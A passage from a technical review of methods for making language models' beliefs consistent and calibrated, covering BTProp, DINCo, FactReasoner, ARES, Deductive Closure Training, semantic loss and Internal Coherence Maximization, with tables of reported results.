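where z is "true" or "false". At the bottom of the tree, β is just the entry from the score table. At the top, the chance that the target is true is β(true) / (β(true) + β(false)).

The next table shows how much one claim with nothing below it multiplies the target's odds.

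| Relation | Claim scored 0.9 or more | Claim scored below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two are equivalent | 2.03 | 0.40 |
| The target entails the claim | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| The claim entails the target | 1.52 | 0.70 |
| The two contradict each other | 0.66 | 1.43 |

If the model rejects two statements that the target entails, the target's odds of being true fall to about a third of their previous value, which lowers the probability of a target with a score of 1 from 67% to 40%. Rejecting a supporting premise also counts against the target, whereas in maieutic prompting a rejected explanation has no effect.

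Split statements need a different rule because their parts must be considered together. If a statement with two parts is false, BTProp treats three possibilities as equally likely: only the first part is false, only the second is, or both are. If both parts score 0.95, BTProp multiplies the statement's odds of being true by about 2.4. If one scores 0.95 and the other 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 0.71.

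### The independence assumption

BTProp multiplies these numbers because it assumes that each score depends only on whether its own statement is true. Under this assumption, once the truth of every statement is fixed, an error in one score doesn't make an error in another more likely. BTProp also assumes that, given the target's truth value, the truth of one premise or correction has no bearing on the truth of another.

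Both assumptions are doubtful. The same model produces all the scores, so one misconception can affect many of them. In the Everest example, each further pair of claims multiplies the odds by 1.91, even if it only restates the first pair with a different temperature. Five pairs would raise the target's chance of truth from 29% to 91%. As with the solvers, better calibration of the individual scores doesn't stop this double counting.

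The second assumption fails for corrections. If three corrections give three different freezing points, at most one can be right. But BTProp connects each correction only to the target, so it assigns each one a 50% chance of being true if the target is false, regardless of the others.

Research on combining AI judges suggests that more evidence may not fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that if a hidden common factor affects all the judges' votes, a method that assumes independence can remain worse than the best possible method no matter how many judges are added. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents sharing a base model can form a false majority because their errors are correlated. These papers study several judges answering the same question, but the problem may be worse for BTProp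 because all its scores come from one model.

BTProp does have an advantage when the scores are inconsistent, because it treats them as noisy observations. The probabilities it computes for the tree are consistent with each other, though they can still be wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) shows that probabilities collected in separate conversations can be so inconsistent that no probability distribution could produce all of them. Recalibration alone won't fix that. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of reducing calibration error left such violations unchanged.

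### Results on three sets of statements

Hou and colleagues tested BTProp with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-3-8B. They used the remaining WikiBio biographies, the science dataset FELM-Science, and FactCheckGPT, which covers a wider range of topics. They mainly compared BTProp with SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that samples 20 more responses from the model and checks whether they conflict with the target statement. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

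| Statements | Model | Simply asking | Chain of thought | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | GPT-3.5 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| WikiBio | Llama-3-8B | 71.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| FELM-Science | GPT-3.5 | 75.5 | 56.3 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| FELM-Science | Llama-3-8B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| FactCheckGPT | GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| FactCheckGPT | Llama-3-8B | 71.9 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 73.9 |

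BTProp beat simply asking the model in all six cases, by 1.7 to 7.6 points. The score frequencies came from biographies but still helped on science questions, which suggests they carry over to some extent.

Its lead over the best alternative was smaller. The paper reports improvements of 3% to 9% over the best competing methods on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT, but the AUROC gains there range from zero to 3.4 points. Some of the larger gains are in the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged statements are false. On FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, BTProp scored 52.3 on this measure, compared with 45.7 for SelfCheckGPT and 37.2 for simply asking the model.

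BTProp did worse than SelfCheckGPT on WikiBio, even though its score frequencies came from that collection. This is probably because invented details in a biography, such as a birthplace, tend to change from one response to the next, so comparing responses exposes them. Such details also have few logical connections to other facts, so a belief tree provides little evidence for checking them.

F1 is much less informative than AUROC on WikiBio. BTProp's F1 of 87.6 and accuracy of 80.4% imply that at least 69% of the sentences were false. A method that flagged every sentence as false would therefore have an F1 of at least 82, and simply asking the model scored 84.5.

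That share of false sentences also conflicts with BTProp's assumption that half of all statements are true. If at most 31% are true, a statement that scores 0.9 or more has at most a 48% chance of being true, rather than 67%. Correcting the assumption for the target would multiply every target's odds by the same number, so the ranking and the AUROC would not change. But someone who read BTProp's output as a probability would trust these statements too much.

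### The comparison with maieutic prompting

The paper also ran maieutic prompting on two of the sets, and by F1 it did far worse than simply asking the model.

| Statements | Model | F1, simply asking | F1, maieutic prompting | Accuracy, simply asking | Accuracy, maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELM-Science | GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| FELM-Science | Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 22.9 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
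| FactCheckGPT | GPT-3.5 | 53.6 | 35.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| FactCheckGPT | Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 39.8 | 60.5 | 66.8 |

This comparison is unfair to maieutic prompting. The other methods give each statement a score, and the researchers chose the cutoff that gave each method its highest F1. Maieutic prompting returns only "true" or "false", so it had no cutoff to tune. It had higher accuracy than simply asking the model in three of the four cases.

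Still, maieutic prompting's low F1 reflects a weakness at catching false statements. On FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, the F1 and accuracy figures imply that it correctly flagged about 3% of all text segments as false, while BTProp correctly flagged about 12%. At least about 12% of the segments were therefore false, and maieutic prompting missed roughly three-quarters or more of them. It achieved its accuracy mostly by accepting statements in a set where most are true.

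The result also limits how far we can generalize from maieutic prompting's earlier gains on common-sense questions. Checking statements from a model's own scientific answers is a different kind of test, and those statements may include more errors that the model believes consistently.

### Corrections helped more than premises

An experiment with GPT-3.5 on FELM-Science compared the three ways of generating claims.

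| Claims in the tree | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three strategies | 79.1 | 56.5 |
| Corrections only | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| None (simply asking) | 75.5 | 42.1 |
| Premises only | 70.2 | 40.4 |
| Splitting only | 67.9 | 43.3 |

A tree built only from premises ranked statements 5.3 points worse than asking the model directly. This result matters beyond BTProp because maieutic prompting, Entailer and REFLEX all depend on reasons that the model writes. The test covered only one model and one set of statements, but it shows that extra claims can make the ranking worse even when a method treats their scores as noisy evidence.

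Corrections alone scored 1.9 points higher than asking the model directly and matched SelfCheckGPT's 77.4. Both methods sample the model's answers and compare them with the statement. The model generates a correction by answering an open question such as "At what temperature does water freeze there?", whereas when it judges a premise it is given a finished claim and may accept it.

The full method gains a further 1.7 points over corrections alone, which suggests that premises and splitting help when the model uses them selectively. Splitting probably helps most with long statements, where one false detail can be easy to miss among several true ones.

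### The cost of the tree

Working up the tree takes little computation, because each branch needs only one pass. Most of the computation goes into generating the claims. Correcting a single statement can take 11 calls to the model: one to write the question, five to answer it and up to five to rewrite the statement.

Hou and colleagues plotted performance against running time on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT improved as it sampled more responses but then leveled off. BTProp took longer and reached a higher score, so more computation alone doesn't explain its advantage. The first version of the paper lists Llama-3-8B as the model used in this comparison, while the revised version lists GPT-3.5.

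### Comparing an answer with its rivals

DINCo, a later method, extends the idea behind corrections. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) argue that models are suggestible, meaning that seeing a claim in the prompt makes a model more confident in it, especially when it has little knowledge of the topic. For instance, a model might give 60% confidence both to the claim that someone was born in 1980 and to the claim that the same person was born in 1990.

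DINCo asks the model about several rival answers, each in a separate conversation, and divides the main answer's confidence by the total:

adjusted confidence = c / max(1, c + weighted sum of the rivals' confidences)

With two birth years at 60% each, the total is 120% and the adjusted confidence is 50%. With five such years, it is 20%. DINCo uses an NLI model to reduce the weight of rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer. This addresses the double counting that BTProp's independence assumption allows. DINCo then averages the result with the share of sampled answers that match the main one. Unlike BTProp, DINCo needs no labeled data.

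Asking about all the rivals in one conversation would take less compute but would make inconsistencies harder to detect. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, seeing its earlier judgments was enough to keep a model consistent. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model can make its confidences add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that DINCo uses as a warning sign.

The DINCo experiments used trivia questions (TriviaQA) and hard factual questions (SimpleQA). In the table, "sampling" means the share of ten sampled answers that match the main one. DINCo uses five samples and five rivals. Calibration error is in percentage points.

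| Model and questions | Measure | Simply asking | Sampling | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Calibration error | 24.0 | 23.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | AUROC | 81.7 | 78.5 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Calibration error | 54.7 | 22.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | AUROC | 64.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | Calibration error | 40.9 | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | AUROC | 61.7 | 74.8 | 76.2 |

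With Qwen3-8B, even 100 samples did not match DINCo, although they required 7.6 times as much computation. When each method made ten calls, DINCo needed about 32% more computation than sampling.

DINCo works much less well when a service returns only text. With GPT-4.1, its calibration error was 16.1 points in this setting, still lower than sampling's, but its AUROC fell to 60.5, far below sampling's 75.0. So the text-only version gave more realistic confidences on average than sampling did, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

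The NLI model is also essential. Dividing by the total (before averaging with the samples) gave Qwen3-8B a calibration error of 17.1 points with the NLI model and 35.8 without it, which is worse than the 24.0 from simply asking. This is presumably because the rivals included many rewordings of the same answer, which counted against it even when it was correct.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin discuss BTProp as related work but don't include it in their experiments, so it isn't clear whether BTProp or DINCo is more accurate. DINCo uses only one kind of relation, the contradiction between rival answers, so unlike BTProp, it can't use a belief about ice to correct a belief about water.

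*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) also uses Bayesian reasoning, but to estimate whether a model's answer rests on well-connected knowledge. The estimate depends on whether the model correctly answers questions about neighboring facts, so the method requires knowing the right answers to those questions.

### Probabilities over retrieved passages

FactReasoner does a similar calculation with retrieved passages. It does not use the model's own confidence, and instead gives each claim a starting probability of 0.5 and each passage 0.99. In one example from *FactReasoner*, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, so the claim's probability falls to 0.32. Adding a third passage that has no direct link to the claim but contradicts the second passage raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

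On labeled biographies, FactReasoner with Llama-3.1-70B reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best methods that ask a model to judge each claim against its passages. Most of the gain came from comparing every claim with all the passages, not just those retrieved for it. When FactReasoner used only the passages retrieved for each claim, F1 was 0.71. Adding the relations between passages made no difference, because most passages agreed with each other.

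The choice of model for judging these relations mattered even more. Replacing Llama with a small NLI model reduced F1 from 0.83 to 0.53. BTProp may have the same weakness, since it relies on a ready-made NLI model for most of its links.

Comparing every claim with every passage takes much more computation than judging each claim directly. A typical biography in the test had 31 claims, so with three passages for each there could be 93 passages and nearly 2,900 comparisons, compared with about 31 direct judgments.

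### Uncertain steps in a chain of reasoning

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies probabilities to step-by-step reasoning. A judge reading the whole chain may accept a step because it follows logically from an earlier one, even if that earlier step was wrong. The paper's method, ARES, checks each step using only earlier claims that are likely to be sound.

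ARES does this by repeated sampling. On each pass through the chain, it keeps each step with a probability equal to how strongly the claims kept so far entail that step. A step's score is the average of these probabilities over all the passes. Suppose the first step has a probability of 0.6, and the second has 0.9 if ARES keeps the first and 0.1 if it doesn't. The second step's score is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58.

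ARES guarantees, for example, that for a chain of ten steps, 265 passes are enough for a 90% chance that every score is within 0.1 of the value that infinitely many passes would give. This guarantee covers sampling error, not whether the steps are correct.

With GPT-4o mini, ARES did best on artificial logic problems designed so that one error would spread to later steps. Its F1, averaged over sound and unsound steps, was 0.90, compared with 0.63 for a model that judged the whole chain at once. On two sets of more natural reasoning, it scored 0.64 and 0.71, within 0.01 of the best alternative. You et al. warn that its scores become unreliable if the model that judges entailment is poorly calibrated.

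## Training a model on its own consistent beliefs

The methods described so far correct a model's answers but leave the model unchanged, so most of the work has to be repeated for each question. Another option is to do this work in advance and then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a small set of examples made from the results. The fine-tuned model can then answer without a solver or an NLI model.

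Training a model this way makes each answer faster to produce. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report that a fine-tuned version of Macaw took 2,405 seconds to run on the BeliefBank questions, compared with 3,669 seconds for ConCoRD. Training can also make answers from separate conversations agree, whereas a solver reconciles only the answers it receives. But a fine-tuned model can still contradict itself.

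Fine-tuning also makes mistakes harder to undo. When ConCoRD reverses a correct answer, the original answer and the model's confidence in it are still available. A model fine-tuned on the same mistake gives the wrong answer itself, probably with more confidence, and any later consistency check would count that answer as evidence.

### Deductive Closure Training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, try to make a model accept what follows from its beliefs and reject what contradicts them. They start with "seed" statements, which come either from a trusted source or from the model itself, and then:

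1. The model writes statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it. In an optional double-check, the model confirms that each relation holds.
2. The model gives each statement, including the seed, a probability of being true.
3. The method picks the most probable consistent set of labels. If a seed is true, everything it implies must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false.
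4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true. For fact-checking, they also train it to answer "false" to the statements labeled false.

Step 3 multiplies the probabilities of all the labels, which amounts to using log-odds as weights and treating every relation as a hard constraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the seed "country music originated in the United Kingdom", 0.2 to the implied statement that country music began in Europe, and 0.9 to the contradicting statement that it began in the American South.

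| Seed | Best labels for the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | Europe true, American South false | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 |
| false | Europe false, American South true | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288 |

The method labels the seed false, although the model initially leaned toward accepting it.

A seed that the model rejects stays rejected, however many of its implications the model accepts. If the seed is false, each of the other statements can take whichever label the model rates more likely, so their agreement with the seed doesn't count in its favor. ConCoRD had a similar problem before its entailment correction. This method also never compares the statements that contradict the seed with each other, so it could label as true both that country music began in Canada and that it began in Australia.

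### Seeds from the model itself

For the unsupervised version, the researchers asked Llama-2-7B for factual claims and got 93 different ones. They then tested the fine-tuned model on CREAK, the same set of claims used to test maieutic prompting. For the supervised version, they took 20 labeled claims from CREAK's training set and used the true ones as seeds. Accuracies are averages over three runs.

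| Source of seeds | Training data | Generated statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training, four examples in the prompt | 0 | 71.7 |
| Model | Seeds only | 93 | 80.0 |
| Model | All statements, without step 3 | 586 | 77.5 |
| Model | Full method | 586 | 83.5 |
| Trusted | Seeds only | 0 | 77.2 |
| Trusted | Full method | 40 | 80.6 |
| Both | Full method | 586 | 84.9 |

The unsupervised version gained 11.8 points, but 8.3 of them came from training on the seeds alone, with no implications or contradictions. The remaining 3.5 points could be due to chance, because results varied by several points between runs. Step 3 seems to matter once the model has written the extra statements, since accuracy was 6 points lower without it. The trusted seeds gave a smaller gain, but there were far fewer of them.

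Akyürek and colleagues also compared training with answering directly from the same kind of graph at query time. They generated statements related to each test claim without using the correct labels. Answering directly from the graph was 77.7% accurate, and training on the double-checked statements reached 85.5%. But training on the related statements alone, again without implications or contradictions, reached 84.5%.

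They also prove that a simplified version of unsupervised training does not lower the model's chance of answering correctly if two conditions hold. At least a share p of the seeds relevant to a question must be correct, and seeing a correct seed must multiply that chance by at least 1/p on average. If 80% of the seeds are correct, a correct seed has to raise the chance by a quarter, for example from 0.40 to 0.50. If only half are correct, a correct seed has to double the chance. The simplified version leaves out step 3, so the guarantee depends on the seeds being mostly right, not on consistency.

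### Seeds from a trusted source

The method can also update a model when the seeds are trusted. The researchers fix each seed as true and discard any generated statement that conflicts with it. They tested this on MQuAKE, which contains invented facts, such as that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo (Finnish baseball), and questions that combine these facts with other knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

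| Method | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Storing the facts in an external memory (MeLLo) | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Deductive Closure Training | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

Training on consequences clearly helped, although the model still got most of the questions wrong. It also helped the model reverse facts it had been trained on. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements about who a celebrity's parent is, the model could name the child of a given parent 2.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% after Deductive Closure Training. Accuracy at naming a celebrity's parent was lower after Deductive Closure Training, at 87.9% compared with 95.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

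Many of the consequences the model generated did not strictly follow. When Akyürek and colleagues checked a sample from the MQuAKE experiments, 30% to 36% were strict implications, although people judged 69% to 78% plausible. The model inferred from the claim about Billups that he was born in Finland, because pesäpallo is popular there. The model can therefore be trained on an unsupported guess even when the seed is trusted.

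### Penalizing violated rules

Calanzone and colleagues build consistency into the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. They use the "semantic loss", which is low when the model gives a high probability to combinations of beliefs that satisfy a rule:

L = −log Σ Π p(label of each statement)

The product runs over the statements in the rule, and the sum runs over every combination of true and false that satisfies it. Only one combination violates the rule "if A, then B", namely A true and B false, so the loss simplifies to

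L = −log(1 − p_A(1 − p_B))

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal", and the rule is that the first implies the second. The loss is −log(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or 0.99. Raising "mortal" to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.09. Lowering "flower" to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.07, so the model can reduce the loss just as well by giving up its true belief that a daffodil is a flower.

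To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues also use a version that fixes A at its known truth value. If A is true, the loss becomes −log(p_A × p_B), which falls only as the model becomes more confident in both statements. This is much like ordinary training on two correct labels, one that people supply and one that follows from the rule. The method therefore trains a model to agree with outside facts and rules, whereas unsupervised Deductive Closure Training uses only the model's own statements.

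### New entities and new kinds of rule

The researchers trained Macaw-Large on facts about seven of BeliefBank's animals and plants and tested it on 85 others. The "conditions" in the table are facts that appear in the if-part of a rule.

| Training facts | Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaided model | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None | ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Conditions only | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.72 |
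| Conditions only | Semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10% of all facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10% of all facts | Semantic loss | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all facts | Semantic loss | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on only the conditions taught the model to answer "false" to almost everything, because about 90% of the facts are false. Training with the semantic loss avoided this and beat ConCoRD. But with a random 10% of all the facts as training data, ordinary fine-tuning already had a slightly higher F1 than the semantic loss.

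The test used new entities, but most of BeliefBank's correct answers follow from the same general rules the model was trained on, so a model that learned those rules well was bound to score well. Calanzone and colleagues themselves suspect that the method generalized because the training and test facts were so similar.

A second experiment used Llama-2-7B to test whether learning one kind of rule helps with others. "Reverse" means consistency with the contrapositive of each implication ("if A, then B" becomes "if not B, then not A").

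| Training | F1 | Implication | Reverse | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Implication rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

After training on implications, the model was nearly always right about the original statements but gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time, so it must have been wrong about nearly all the negations. It may have learned to ignore the word "not". Training on both implications and negations fixed most of this problem but lowered F1 to 0.75. Consistency on one kind of rule therefore did not reliably transfer to another, and a high score on one kind is weak evidence of consistency on the others.

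The combined training carried over better to new subjects. The researchers trained the model on six broad categories from ConceptNet, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 more specific ones. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, while the untrained model scored 0.47 when given a few examples. But reverse consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

In Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a base model labels a whole set of statements without any correct labels to learn from. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for the labels D that maximize

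U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is "mutual predictability". The method computes it by hiding each label in turn, having the model predict it from all the others, and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden labels. I(D) is the number of logical conflicts, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, another is that hacking a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the other two are their opposites. Logical consistency requires only that a statement and its opposite get opposite labels. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless meets this requirement, but so does labeling lying and hacking as more harmless. Mutual predictability favors the first labeling because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

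Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give eight random statements random labels.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a conflict, try the consistent labels for the two statements involved and keep the best-scoring ones.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

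The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

The logical term has little weight in the score. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, so raising the probability of a single label from 0.60 to 0.63 adds 2.4 points. A conflict subtracts only two points, one for each order in which the formula counts the pair. This may be why maximizing U left many conflicts in place and the researchers needed the separate repair in step 3.

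### What ICM achieved

The next table compares Llama 3.1 models trained on different labels. In Alpaca, the model judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, and in the gender test, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Test | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Dataset's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (checking solutions) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
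| Alpaca | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels on three tests. It did better than the dataset's labels on Alpaca, where each label is a single crowdworker's judgment. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an earlier method that relies on logical consistency alone, did much worse, scoring 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. CCS searches inside the model for a feature that has opposite values for a statement and its negation, but many features other than truth do that.

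Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's responses during training. On average, the resulting assistant, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, matched one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

They consider mutual predictability the more important term. Removing the logical checks made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, however, the search without them almost always ended by giving every statement the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

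ICM fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended concept. The researchers built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the joint probability the model gives them when it predicts each answer from the previous ones. They prove that favoring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of its kind when a few correct labels are available and the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the real distribution of answers. On this theory, the correct information comes from pretraining, and favoring coherence only brings it out. For training with no labels, they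 offer only a conjecture. ICM also optimizes a slightly different objective from the one they analyze.

### Simpler methods did nearly as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success depends on ICM itself. They first gave the base models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones, so much of the improvement came from showing the model what the task looked like.

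They then had the model label some statements, made the labels consistent, used them as examples for labeling more, and repeated this. Fine-tuning on the results closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. For GSM8K and Alpaca, making the model's first answers consistent and training on them was almost enough. Logic therefore seems to contribute more than Wen and colleagues suggest, at least where it is clear which answers exclude each other. Two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, so the method can keep the one the model is more confident in.

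Shrivastava and colleagues also found that correct labels leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. The consistency check required answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and the false answers London, Rome and Moscow all had to get the same label. If the model recognized one as false, the check corrected the others too. This may have inflated ICM's score of 90.9%.

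Their attempts to reproduce ICM with its published code and original settings went badly. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 examples. Without correct labels to measure accuracy against, a user would not know when to stop the search.

When the training sets grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained about 10 points, but the simpler unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that large amounts of correct data add knowledge to a model, whereas unsupervised labels only bring out knowledge it already has.

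### When the consistent answer is wrong

Fine-tuning the model on REFLEX's repaired graph in the river-delta case would have replaced a correct belief with a false one. None of the papers tracks individual false beliefs through training to measure how often this happens, but some of their experiments give indirect evidence.

Akyürek and colleagues tested their unsupervised model on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false (for example, that Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland). They report how often the model got both right and how often it called both true. The other two columns can be calculated from these figures and the overall accuracy.

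| Training | Both right | Both called true | Both called false | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 34.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Seeds only | 47.6 | 20.4 | 28.8 | 3.2 |
| Seeds and contradictions | 47.6 | 12.0 | 36.8 | 3.6 |
| Full method | 49.6 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 3.6 |

A model can be consistent yet wrong about both claims in a pair, accepting the false one and rejecting the true one. Such errors became rarer with training, but training on the seeds alone reduced them just as much. Adding contradictions made the model accept both claims less often, but mainly because it rejected both more often. It did not get more pairs right. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce false beliefs in some subjects without their tests detecting it.

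With the semantic loss, a wrong rule could lead to a consistent error. Calanzone and colleagues warn that incorrect rules could make a model less consistent and less fluent, but they did not test this by training a model on such rules.

When Wen and colleagues started ICM with eight wrong labels, its accuracy fell only moderately, so early mistakes don't necessarily spread. ICM's labels also worked much better than equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, its wrong labels are probably mistakes the model was already inclined to make, and training on them would reinforce those mistakes.

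In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether such methods settle on something other than the truth. They tested CCS, several other methods, and the repeated-labeling method, which they used as a substitute for ICM because it needs less compute. They did no fine-tuning, so the tests show what kind of labels a model might learn from but don't show what it would learn.

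In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a math problem, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another, the methods judged whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Such labels can be consistent and easy to predict from each other, so neither term in ICM's objective would necessarily penalize them.

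When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, every unsupervised method assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the math. Discarding low-confidence labels before training would therefore not reliably remove the questions that a model can't answer.

The researchers could measure these failures only because they had the correct labels, which would be missing in the cases unsupervised training is meant for. They also tried adding labeled examples from an easier task to indicate to the model which feature was truth. This helped in some tests but not reliably.

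## Whether consistent beliefs are more often true

Methods that repair contradictions rely on the assumption that a consistent set of beliefs contains fewer false ones. Suppose a model judges two logically equivalent claims, such as "Anna is older than Ben" and "Ben is younger than Anna", and judges each correctly 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, it is right about both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and wrong about both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two judgments agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right in 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%, of cases, compared with 70% for each judgment alone.

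If the errors are fully shared, the model is wrong about one claim exactly when it is wrong about the other. The judgments then always agree and are correct 70% of the time, so agreement gives no information about whether they are right. The middle row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Judgments conflict | Accuracy when they agree |
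|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 9% | 42% | 84% |
| Partly shared | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% | 75% |
| Fully shared | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The 84% applies only to pairs that already agree. A repair method also has to resolve the other 42% of pairs, in which exactly one judgment is right. If it chooses which judgment to keep at random, half of these pairs end up with both judgments right and half with both wrong. Every pair is then consistent, but overall accuracy is 49% + 21% = 70%, the same as before the repair.

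In general, if a share d of the pairs conflict and the repair keeps the true judgment in a share q of those conflicts, accuracy changes by

d × (q − 1/2)

With independent errors, accuracy rises by 7 points when q = 2/3 and falls by about 4 when q = 0.4. The gain therefore depends on how often errors produce a conflict and on whether the repair picks the correct side. ConCoRD's repairs were usually right on the BeliefBank questions, where 72% of its reversals of Macaw-3B's answers were correct. REFLEX made beliefs much more consistent but barely changed accuracy.

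The calculation also assumes that the two claims are equally easy to judge, which is often false. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of Gu and Chen's base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of the groups. In at least 92% of the groups with a mistake, then, the model answered the plainly worded question correctly and got a reworded version wrong. A repair that gave each wording equal weight could replace a correct answer with a wrong one if the model misread several of the reworded versions.

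### Errors that repeat

Sampling more answers will not reveal a mistake that a model makes every time it is asked. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mistakes are. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and 15 more answers sampled with some randomness, then used an NLI model to check whether all 16 had the same meaning. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 did.

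In one study, researchers tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The researchers then tested how well several methods separate wrong answers from right ones. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across four models and two question sets.

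| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings among sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
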